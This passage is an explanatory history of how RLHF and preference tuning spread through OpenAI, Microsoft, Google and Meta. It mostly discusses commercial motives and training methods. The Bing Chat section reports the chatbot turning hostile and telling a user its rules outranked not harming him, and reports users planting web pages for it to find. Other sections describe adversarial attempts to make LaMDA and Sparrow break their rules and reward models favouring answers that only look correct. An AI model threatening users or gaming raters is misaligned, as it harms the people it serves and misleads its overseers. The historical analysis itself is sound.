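The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year said in a forum discussion that the big jump in quality came with text-davinci-002 and that the gain from text-davinci-003 was much less clear. But the two models may also have been trained on different data, because OpenAI said it generally used the best datasets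 available when it trained each model. And FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, already relied on a good deal of human judgement, so a comparison with plain SFT might have shown a larger gain.

The public's enthusiasm came at the last step, when OpenAI kept the same training method but added conversational training data and a free chat window. This favours the chat window as an explanation, though text-davinci-003 had been out too briefly to find its own audience. One forum member had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 to see whether its dialogue could pass for a person's, and was unimpressed. The same person tried ChatGPT the day it came out and thought it was clearly better at dialogue. So the model had probably improved too, but this reaction doesn't show whether RLHF or the new conversational data was responsible.

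### The ten-billion-dollar dispute

The most detailed argument about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success was in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. Habryka found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success, since he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited ChatGPT with starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and thought these effects equaled about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities research. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

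Christiano replied that three other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, it had made the chatbot easy to reach, and most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. ChatGPT made people notice, though Christiano thought they would have done so by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He expected that a ChatGPT trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

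Habryka thought this last claim was probably the crux. He argued that RLHF lets a developer train for a much wider range of goals, and that writing enough good examples by hand would have been far more painful. He also thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over controversial output. Christiano disagreed about control because a written example specifies exactly what the model should say. He attributed the failures of earlier chatbots to much weaker underlying models, but conceded that SFT produces worse results. Both therefore thought RLHF had improved ChatGPT, but they disagreed about whether the public would have noticed its absence.

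They also disagreed about whether companies would have adopted RLHF without the people who developed it for safety reasons. Habryka said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built an RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is at least a partial exception. Christiano thought Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

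Habryka also recalled Christiano arguing, in conversations before the launch, that if RLHF were a bottleneck to selling AI, people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering this. If his memory is right, at least one of the method's inventors took the low commercial interest before November 2022 as evidence that RLHF would not make much money soon.

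Habryka defended the $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about 50%, and that half of the variation depended on whether products succeeded. Product success would therefore affect $50 billion to $125 billion of investment. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this amount to be worth $10 billion, which Habryka found plausible because he considered it by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

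Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid average salaries of $300,000 and spent two dollars on capital for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees to work on AI. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. If so, an extra $10 billion would have been a proportionally much larger change than Habryka's calculation implied, and harder to attribute to one chatbot.

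Christiano at first called the estimate "totally unreasonable". He changed his mind when he realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had increased it by 2% to 5%. They then estimated how much sooner ChatGPT would bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Christiano estimated one to four weeks and Habryka closer to eight to sixteen, partly because Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does.

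This agreement was about ChatGPT as a whole and left RLHF's share unresolved. If RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, as Habryka thought, it was responsible for at least $5 billion of the $10 billion. If a supervised version would have done nearly as well, the figure is much smaller. OpenAI never released a supervised version of ChatGPT, so neither man could test his view directly. Christiano also had his own work to defend, and Habryka had a stake in his argument, made over the previous two years, that RLHF would help companies sell AI.

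### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, a few weeks into the dispute, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and began admitting people from a waiting list. The release seemed to offer a test of the question in dispute. Users soon found that the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, could become hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* quotes a conversation in which it discovered that a user named Marvin von Hagen had published its rules on Twitter, and told him that those rules were more important than not harming him. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected many such conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and judged them definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen.

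Microsoft said that long sessions, of 15 or more questions, could lead to answers in a tone it had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and it later relaxed the limits in steps. The limits made the worst conversations rarer without changing the model. They also prevented long conversations, which had been part of ChatGPT's appeal.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposed an explanation in a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He guessed that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, and that this version had never gone through RLHF. He thought Microsoft had instead hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues and perhaps some existing datasets. Willison summarised the theory in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, writing that Microsoft wanted to release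 AI search before Google did and that OpenAI may have been unwilling to share its years of user feedback and expensive training data.

Gwern later added a note saying that events had confirmed his guess. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been using GPT-4, but the evidence about RLHF is much weaker. A forum commenter cited a Twitter reply from 1 March in which someone at Microsoft said that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF by then, but not that the February version lacked it. OpenAI told Heaven only that Microsoft had customised one of its next-generation models for search, and that the model incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Those advances could include RLHF.

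Habryka nevertheless thought Gwern's theory supported his side. If it was right, Bing showed what a company got from the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF, because more supervised training would still leave failures far worse than ChatGPT's. Christiano accepted that Microsoft had trained the model poorly, but thought SFT on highly rated data could have done much better. He noted that Bing often repeated itself, and said that even text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA didn't do this, though neither used RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet.

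Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to its training method. It searched the web and put the results into its prompt. Gwern thought this made the behaviour worse, because some users were deliberately publishing pages for Bing to find. Hubinger suggested that these failures might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. Bing had a new base model, web search and a rushed schedule, so it provides little evidence about how much RLHF alone contributes.

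Microsoft's usage figures do not fit the description "economically unviable" either. On 8 March the company said that Bing had passed 100 million daily active users. Most were using ordinary search, but Microsoft said that millions were using the preview with the chatbot, that about a third of these were new to Bing, and that they had held more than 45 million chats. People clearly still wanted to use the chatbot after its hostile conversations. These figures came from Microsoft itself, and the chatbot was free and much discussed, so they do not show that it made money. But Microsoft restricted the chatbot instead of withdrawing it, which suggests that it saw the problem as serious but manageable.

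Bing's trouble is more relevant to brand safety. Gwern pointed out that a small difference between two models on ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how profitable each will be once hostile users have access to them. If so, Christiano could be right that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002 on typical tasks, and Habryka could also be right that RLHF mattered commercially. A large company can tolerate slightly less helpful answers much more easily than news reports of its chatbot making threats.

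### Comparisons with the same underlying model

The InstructGPT experiments avoid some of these problems, because OpenAI applied SFT and RLHF to the same base model. The largest RLHF model won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 and about 73% with the SFT model. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates into score differences of about 1.73 over GPT-3 and 0.99 over the SFT model. The SFT model would then score about 0.74 higher than GPT-3, so people would prefer its answers to GPT-3's about 68% of the time.

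By this calculation, preference tuning accounted for roughly half of the total improvement and SFT for the rest. The split is approximate because the calculation assumes that one set of scores explains both comparisons, and people's choices are not that consistent. Half is a substantial share, but it does not support the claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT also had a better base model and conversational training data.

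The comparison is less favourable to RLHF if the alternative is better supervised training, since a company that spent its whole annotation budget on good dialogues might have produced a better chatbot than OpenAI's SFT baseline. The 2020 summarisation work gives some reason to doubt that more effort on SFT would have closed the gap, because a small preference-tuned model there did better than an SFT model ten times its size. But summarising a post is a narrow task with a fairly clear standard, while a general chatbot has to do many things for which people want different kinds of answer. FeedME is another alternative that the 73% figure does not cover.

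Such experiments also don't show whether people would have used a chatbot trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators choose between two answers side by side, but a person with one free chatbot has nothing to compare it with and may be delighted with an answer that would lose 73% of the time. SFT could therefore be enough to attract a very large audience. The difference matters more once users can switch between chatbots from several companies, which began to happen in 2023.

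The same experiments also complicate the idea that RLHF mainly prevents bad answers, since the SFT version was less toxic than the RLHF version, whose annotators had put helpfulness first. Preference tuning can probably reduce embarrassing output with less work than written examples can, because annotators only have to mark it down, but the company has to ask them to. Bing might have behaved well with supervised training on careful data, or badly with RLHF and careless instructions.

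### What competitors had to decide

In early 2023 a competitor could copy every ingredient of ChatGPT without knowing which one had made it successful. For a company that already had a large base model, preference tuning added little to the computing bill. Annotators cost more than the extra computing, but it was risky to leave out the method that the press was calling ChatGPT's secret. Even a manager who found Christiano's argument convincing might have paid for RLHF as insurance.

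ChatGPT's launch could therefore have spread preference tuning even if the tuning contributed only modestly to its success. A company's decision to adopt RLHF after the launch is also weak evidence that it was worried about catastrophic risk, since a small expected gain in quality was enough to justify the decision. Bing had meanwhile given large companies a second commercial reason to adopt it. They had a lot to lose, so they had cause to worry about a chatbot's worst answers as well as its average ones. Agarwal told Heaven that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right.

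## Google: from LaMDA and Sparrow to Bard and Gemini

Google had a chatbot of its own well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2022, the same month OpenAI offered InstructGPT to its customers, Google researchers described LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation and tuned for safety. In September, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Neither was generally available when ChatGPT came out, which suggests that research on safe dialogue was not enough to make a company release a preference-tuned chatbot.

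### How Google tuned LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models held better conversations, but that size alone did little for safety. The paper tried to improve models of up to 137 billion parameters on three measures: quality, safety and groundedness. Quality meant that a reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Safety meant that it met a list of objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias, which Google had derived from its published AI Principles. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, groundedness was the share supported by authoritative sources.

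Google paid online crowdworkers to produce the data. For quality, they held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other workers rated each reply. For safety, they held 8,000 conversations. Some workers chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to provoke the model into breaking the safety objectives. Three other workers checked each reply. For groundedness, they held 4,000 conversations in which they looked up LaMDA's claims and rewrote its replies to fit the evidence.

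The researchers trained LaMDA to predict the quality and safety ratings, so that the same model could write replies and judge them. It wrote several candidate replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the others by a weighted score:

quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would say the reply had that quality. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4. It narrowly beats a livelier reply with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, which scores 3.3, because making sense counts three times as much as the other two qualities. The user saw only the winner.

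Google also used the predicted ratings to choose training data. It scored 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept the best 800,000 and trained LaMDA to imitate them. This resembles FeedME, the method OpenAI used for its commercial models during most of 2022. LaMDA's training was not preference tuning, because Google used no reinforcement learning and its workers rated each reply by itself instead of choosing between two. But Google already had paid raters and a model that predicted their ratings, which are the most laborious parts of an RLHF pipeline.

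The tuning worked well for how little data it needed, less than 0.001% of what Google had used to train the base model. Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA in the role of Mount Everest, answering questions about itself. Crowdworkers found 65% of its replies in that role helpful, compared with 18% for the base model, but about 30% of its replies stated facts without a known source. Overall, 73.2% of LaMDA's replies with factual claims had support from known sources, and it still did worse than the crowdworkers on safety and groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues said their recipe could eventually lead to versions ready for production.

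Google put more effort into harmlessness than OpenAI had for InstructGPT, and collected more conversations for safety than for quality or groundedness. Part of the motive was compliance with its AI Principles, which were a public pledge. Thoppilan and colleagues say their safety work can be understood "at a high level" as aligning AI with human values, but the objectives concern replies that ordinary users would find harmful or offensive, and would have served brand safety equally well.

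### Sparrow and its rules

DeepMind published its work on Sparrow ten weeks before ChatGPT's launch. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained two reward models. For the first, people chose their favorite of several answers to the same question. Some answers came with evidence from a Google search, so this reward model also learned when an answer needed support.

The second reward model detected violations of a list of rules, including bans on making threats, insulting people and claiming to be human. DeepMind trained it on conversations in which participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for answers that people liked and that broke no rules. Raters judged each rule separately, which showed DeepMind more precisely what had gone wrong than a single choice between two answers would have.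 OpenAI's annotators, by contrast, had to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness together in one ranking.

When asked factual questions, Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. Participants judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, not whether it was true, because even experts have difficulty checking such answers. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, whereas the original dialogue model broke rules about three times as often.

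DeepMind linked this work to much more capable AI. It hoped that conversations between people and machines would help people judge and correct systems "too complex to understand without machine help". Christiano had hoped for the same kind of remedy. DeepMind said this before chatbots had a mass market, and it asked readers interested in safe artificial general intelligence to apply for jobs on its alignment team. This is good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk was a motive at DeepMind, but it doesn't show what motivated the managers of Google's products.

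Sparrow is weaker evidence on Habryka's question of whether companies would have developed RLHF without the influence of Christiano and his colleagues. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who led the project, had worked with Christiano at OpenAI on the 2019 experiments with GPT-2. Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind considered Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready to deploy.

### Why Google held back

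On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told a *Fortune* conference that Google had to be thoughtful about the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that AI presented (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave employees a narrower explanation at a company meeting that month, when some asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity for Google. He said the company had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, so it had to move more conservatively. CNBC reported his answer, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* summarised the report. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* also said executives were concerned that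 releasing LaMDA and other models too quickly could damage the brand.

Dean's answer is mainly about brand safety. A wrong answer about medicine is as dangerous to the reader whether it comes from Google or a start-up, but Google had far more trust and search business to lose. Google would also reach more people and so do more harm, but Dean spoke of the risk to Google's reputation. The employees he was talking to feared that Google was being too slow, and an argument about harm to the public would have impressed them at least as much if he had wanted to make one.

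Manyika's remarks were broader, but he was speaking in public and his job was to think about AI's effects on society. Google's leaders thus spoke of responsibility in public and reputation in private, as one would expect of a company concerned about its brand. But some of Google's critics thought its caution went further. According to The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, employees said that before ChatGPT the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethics of building it into search. These employees were complaining about Google's later conduct and had little reason to flatter it, so some people at Google probably did worry about harm for its own sake.

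Google may instead have held back its models because they were not yet useful enough to release. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out, told *Fortune* (2023) that it impressed him at first but then disappointed him in "a million little ways", and he had little use for it. *Fortune* also thought that Google was more cautious than OpenAI about giving people access. Sloan's opinion of one experimental tool is not much evidence about LaMDA, but executives may prefer to say they are holding back a product out of caution when it is unfinished.

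Google intended to move soon. According to Slashdot, chief executive Sundar Pichai called 2023 a "point of inflection" for the use of AI in conversation and search at the same meeting, and said the company could "ship new stuff".

### The hundred-day chatbot

In December *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. *Wired* published a longer account in 2025, after speaking to more than 50 current and former employees. According to Quartz's summary of that account, Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor because it feared falling behind in a race it had been leading. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the chatbot, said that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". She was speaking after the project had produced one of the top-ranked chatbots, so she may have remembered the balance between quality and speed as better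 than it was.

The table sets out the main dates, with what Google or DeepMind said about the tuning at each point.

| Date | Event | What the company said about tuning |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google describes LaMDA | Ratings, filtering and imitation, with no reinforcement learning |
| 22 September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow | RLHF with a separate reward model for rules |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
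| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, which runs on a small version of LaMDA | Outside feedback and internal testing |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to people in the US and UK who join a waiting list | "Human feedback and evaluation" |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory | |
| By 10 May 2023 | Google has moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2 | Products may perform differently from the models in the PaLM 2 report |
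| 19 October 2023 | Google updates its overview of Bard | RLHF, by name |
| December 2023 | Google introduces the Gemini models | Post-training for quality, particular abilities and safety |

Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and released it after 111 days, so the team came close to its deadline. *An important next step on our AI journey*, the February announcement, said that the smaller version of LaMDA needed much less computing power, which would let Google serve more people and collect more feedback. Google also promised that Bard would meet a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness", the three measures from the LaMDA paper. Its earlier safety research therefore influenced the product, even though Google set the schedule in response to a competitor.

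Before the release, Google asked its employees to test Bard and rewrite its poor answers. This was a form of SFT, and it suited Google because the company was in a hurry and thousands of educated employees could start writing immediately, with no need to hire and train annotators. In mid-March employees also began testing a larger version called "Big Bard", according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*.

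Google released Bard cautiously in some respects. In *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), Google executives Hsiao and Collins called it an experiment and said Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, as Microsoft had recently done with Bing Chat. They also included one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Users could choose between several drafts of an answer. Their choices could have served as preference data, although Hsiao and Collins present the drafts only as a convenience.

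### Employees who objected

Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google employees for an investigation published in April 2023. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint, quotes one tester calling Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked Bard how to land a plane and regularly got instructions that would cause a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Google released it anyway, and the employees said the company was giving less priority to its ethical commitments to keep up with competitors.

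Bloomberg also reported that Google had overruled safety reviewers who objected. According to 9to5Google's summary of the investigation, *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*, the company told its ethics teams not to get in the way and mostly ignored the feedback it had requested from employees. In public, however, Google's Hsiao and Collins wrote that the AI Principles guided the work on Bard and that the company continued to focus on quality and safety.

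Eighteen people are a tiny part of Google's workforce, and those who talk to a reporter about ethical lapses are probably unhappier than their colleagues. But Bloomberg also had screenshots of the internal discussion. The complaints about planes and diving concern physical danger, so a company whose main concern was preventing harm would have had good reason to delay the launch until it had dealt with them.

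### The people who rated Bard

Google also paid thousands of outside workers to check Bard's answers. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that they worked for contractors including Appen and Accenture, and that some earned as little as $14 an hour. They had minimal training and worked to "frenzied deadlines", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Bot Trained by 'Scared, Stressed, Underpaid' Workers* (2023). Business Insider's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023) cites instructions that allowed as little as three minutes to review an answer.

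The workers rated how helpful Bard's answers were and flagged offensive content. OnLabor (2023), a blog about labour law, noted that some answers gave medicine doses or information about state laws. Raters said they often had neither the background to tell whether an answer was right nor the time to check. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), one contractor said a "culture of fear" made it harder to get the quality and teamwork Google wanted.

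Under these conditions, a rater with three minutes and no medical training can tell whether an answer is clear, polite and confident, but not whether a dose is safe. A reward model trained on such judgements will favour answers that merely look right, the danger Christiano had described. Google's wish for a useful and inoffensive product on a tight schedule explains its instructions better than concern about catastrophic risk does.

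These accounts call for caution because the contractors spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs, and saw only their own part of the process. The existence of raters also does not prove that Google was using RLHF, since a developer can use ratings just to measure quality. The complaints continued after the initial rush. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a September 2025 investigation by *The Guardian* into thousands of "overworked, underpaid" people who trained Google's AI. A recruiter had contacted one of them in the spring of 2024, more than a year after Bard's release.

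### When RLHF entered Bard and Gemini

*An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), as updated on 19 October 2023, lists RLHF among Google's methods for improving Bard. It is less clear whether the first public version had gone through RLHF. The release post, by Hsiao and Collins, mentions only human feedback and evaluation, which could mean RLHF, answers rewritten by employees, or the kind of ratings Google had used for LaMDA. The post gives no number of annotators or comparisons.

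Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, but what it disclosed about that model does not show how it trained Bard. In the abstract of the model's technical report, which *PaperGuide* (2026) reproduces, Google distinguishes the base models from their fine-tuned variants and from the products that use them. It warns readers not to expect a product to perform exactly as the report describes. Bard also improved for reasons unrelated to preference tuning. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the new model helped Bard write and debug code, and Hsiao said that coding soon became one of its most popular uses.

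Google was more open about Gemini, which later gave its name to the chatbot. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report, describes post-training with reward models and RLHF. Google's stated aims were to improve overall quality, strengthen particular abilities such as coding and use of many languages, and ensure that the model met alignment and safety criteria. For the chatbot, it wanted answers that were "safe, factually grounded, and helpful". By this time, Google was using one process to pursue both product quality and safety, so these aims do not show how much each goal motivated it.

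Google researchers gave a similar mixture of reasons in *PERL* (2024), a paper on reducing the computing resources RLHF needs by training fewer of a model's parameters. They write that tuning on human preferences makes models better at following instructions and helps with qualities that are hard to express in a formula, such as safety. They also released two sets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for conversations about ordering coffee and buying tickets. Their work on efficiency suggests that they expected RLHF to be used often, and the choice of conversations suggests that they had ordinary commercial uses in mind.

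Google eventually recovered from its late start. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), the company said in May 2026 that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Google has also built AI into its most important products and is developing ways to use it to make more money from advertising. These results show that the product motive was reasonable, though they aren't evidence of what Google's managers wanted in 2023.

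### Did preference tuning make the release acceptable?

The sequence of events suggests that safety research came first and that ChatGPT's success then led Google to turn it into a product. But Google may instead have held LaMDA back because it was unsafe, and released Bard once tuning had made it safe enough. In that case, concern about safety explains both the delay and the adoption of preference tuning, and ChatGPT affected only the timing.

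Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that LaMDA's responses were less safe than those of crowdworkers, people could still trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, and even Google's critics described the company as cautious before November 2022. Without some way to reduce offensive and false answers, Google might have waited longer to release a chatbot.

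The second half is much less convincing. If tuning had removed the obstacle, Bard's safety testers should have been more willing to approve it in March 2023. Instead, testers reported dangerous answers, and Google overruled reviewers who objected. Google also set its 100-day deadline before it could know how safe the chatbot would be. More likely, Google came to accept more risk because waiting had become more harmful to its business.

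Google's choice of model also suggests that it was not waiting for preference tuning to make a release safe. By September 2022, Alphabet had Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and had published measurements of how often it broke its rules. Google might have been expected to build Bard on Sparrow, but it used a small version of LaMDA. It may have had practical reasons, since DeepMind was a separate organisation until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and a small model was cheaper to offer to large numbers of people. However, Google merged the two laboratories only after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and had not needed their combined safety research badly enough to do so earlier.

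A weaker version of the counter-reading is plausible. Google launched Bard with a waiting list, short conversations and users in two countries, and preference tuning may have given it the confidence to relax these restrictions later. If so, Google spent money on RLHF in 2023 partly to protect its brand and partly to make Bard as useful as ChatGPT. DeepMind researchers, by contrast, had said they were interested in controlling much more capable systems before there was a market for chatbots. Their work gave Google a head start in preference tuning, but it did not persuade the company to release a chatbot.

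## Meta: from Galactica to Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's researchers have spoken more openly about why they adopted preference tuning than those at any other large developer. Two of them have described in interviews what the company wanted from language models before ChatGPT launched and how that changed within weeks of the launch.

### Two failed launches

In August 2022 Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3. The New York Times (2023) calls it a flop that attracted very little notice. The chatbot said that Donald Trump was still president, and it told one user that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "creepy".

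On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science that could write academic articles and solve maths problems. It wrote a research paper on the history of bears in space when a user asked for one. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

Ross Taylor, who led the research on Galactica and has since left Meta, explained the launch to Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said language models were not a priority at Meta at the time. His team had seven or eight people, compared with perhaps 200 at OpenAI, and wanted to be first. They knew the public might not be ready for such a demo, especially from Meta, but thought it would quickly show them how people used the model. Taylor considers the criticism overblown, but says the team probably took much more risk than it should have.

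Some of the trouble came from the demo's settings. Taylor says the model was good at citing papers, but the team had made its output more random to improve the prose, which made the citations less accurate. The team also blocked certain words, which caused a separate backlash because some of them had inoffensive uses.

Galactica's failure could have given Meta a brand-safety motive for adopting RLHF. Taylor isn't sure that RLHF would have helped, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election. He thinks the new technology was always going to take off at a company with "less reputational baggage". Jeff Dean gave Google's employees a similar reason for moving slowly. ChatGPT came out 12 days after Meta withdrew the demo, so nobody can know what Meta would have learned from Galactica alone.

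### What Meta's leaders asked for

Thomas Scialom worked on Galactica and then led the post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3. In 2024 he told the podcast Latent Space that the Galactica team had used neither SFT nor RLHF. He said that after ChatGPT came out, Meta's leaders wanted researchers to make "a ChatGPT as soon as possible".

Scialom was then working on Galactica Instruct, a version that would follow instructions inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. A user could ask it to swap two columns in a table, or to find a paper and insert the citation. Because of the backlash against Galactica, Meta never released it, but Scialom says it was the company's first annotation project for RLHF. He doesn't say when the project began, but Taylor says the Galactica team already had an agreement with Overleaf, so the plan may be older than ChatGPT.

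According to The New York Times, Zuckerberg became interested partly because of a warning from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, LeCun told him that Facebook and Instagram could become extinct unless the company matched OpenAI's technology and developed an assistant that could do things on the internet for its users. Zuckerberg was also frustrated that Meta's AI worked out of sight inside its apps, and he wanted the world to recognise it.

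Researchers in Paris had almost finished a model called Genesis and wanted to release it for anyone to use and modify. Meta's legal and policy staff objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on the company's platforms, and warned that Meta would be blamed if people misused the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, said an open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. The staff raised these brand-safety and compliance concerns as reasons not to release the model, and the *Times* does not report that anyone proposed preference tuning to address them.

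In late January 2023 Zuckerberg decided to go ahead. Meta renamed the model LLaMA and gave 4,000 outside researchers access to it. It was a base model, not tuned to be a chatbot. Within days somebody posted it on the message board 4chan, and researchers at Stanford showed that it could easily produce racist material. On 6 June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach risky and comparing it unfavourably with ChatGPT.

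By then Meta was well into its work on Llama 2, which it trained between January and July 2023, according to its *Model Details*. The senators' letter therefore came too late to explain Meta's decision to use preference tuning, but the lawyers' warnings were in time to influence how much of the work Meta devoted to safety.

### From written answers to comparisons

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a chatbot called Llama 2-Chat. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that some publicly released base models already matched closed ones such as GPT-3, but that none was a suitable substitute for "product" models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They attributed this to heavy tuning on human preferences, which made the closed products more usable and safer. Their explanation closely matches the definition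 of the product motive, with safety as a second benefit.

The team began SFT with public datasets, but found many of them too uniform and too poor in quality. It got better results by setting aside millions of these examples and paying annotators to write far fewer, stopping at 27,540.

Scialom had not planned to stop so early. He told Latent Space that he had millions of dollars for annotation and was accountable for producing a model that could compete with GPT-3.5. He intended to buy about 100,000 more written answers. He also planned to collect some comparisons "because everyone is doing it", although training a model on judgements of its own output seemed strange to him. His admission that he was following others is more credible because it does not flatter him.

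A few weeks later, evaluators compared the model's answers with the annotators' and preferred the model's most of the time. Scialom first suspected that the annotators were bad, but he checked and found that the model was good. Touvron and colleagues report a similar check more cautiously, saying that in 180 examples the model's answers were "often competitive" with the annotators'. If the model could already write as well as the annotators, paying for more of their writing would teach it little.

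Scialom's second reason was that judging is easier than writing. He says he is terrible at writing haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. A model trained to imitate people cannot become better than the best of them, but annotators who compare answers can reward one that none of them could have written. Touvron and colleagues recall that many of the team at first preferred SFT and found reinforcement learning "a somewhat shadowy field". They changed their minds because reinforcement learning worked well for the money and time it took.

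*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, can be read as an argument against spending so much on annotation. Touvron and colleagues cite it for the finding that a limited set of clean examples can be enough for SFT to produce a high-quality model. Meta also found that a few tens of thousands of good examples were enough for SFT. But it then kept improving the model with comparisons, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew. A group that could not afford a million comparisons could reasonably stop after SFT, which would have avoided most of what Meta spent on annotation.

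Asked how much of the improvement came from RLHF versus SFT, Scialom answered "100% to RLHF", though he added that some SFT had to come first. This supports Habryka's high estimate of RLHF's contribution, although Scialom was judging the model's quality, not its appeal to the public.

### A million comparisons and two reward models

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons as it took on more annotators and they gained experience. The total was 1,418,091, more than 50 for every written example. Weekly collection mattered because a reward model trained on an old chatbot's answers soon becomes unreliable at judging those of a new one.

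Touvron and colleagues used the strength of each preference in training. They subtracted a margin, m, inside the usual loss:

loss = −log(sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)).

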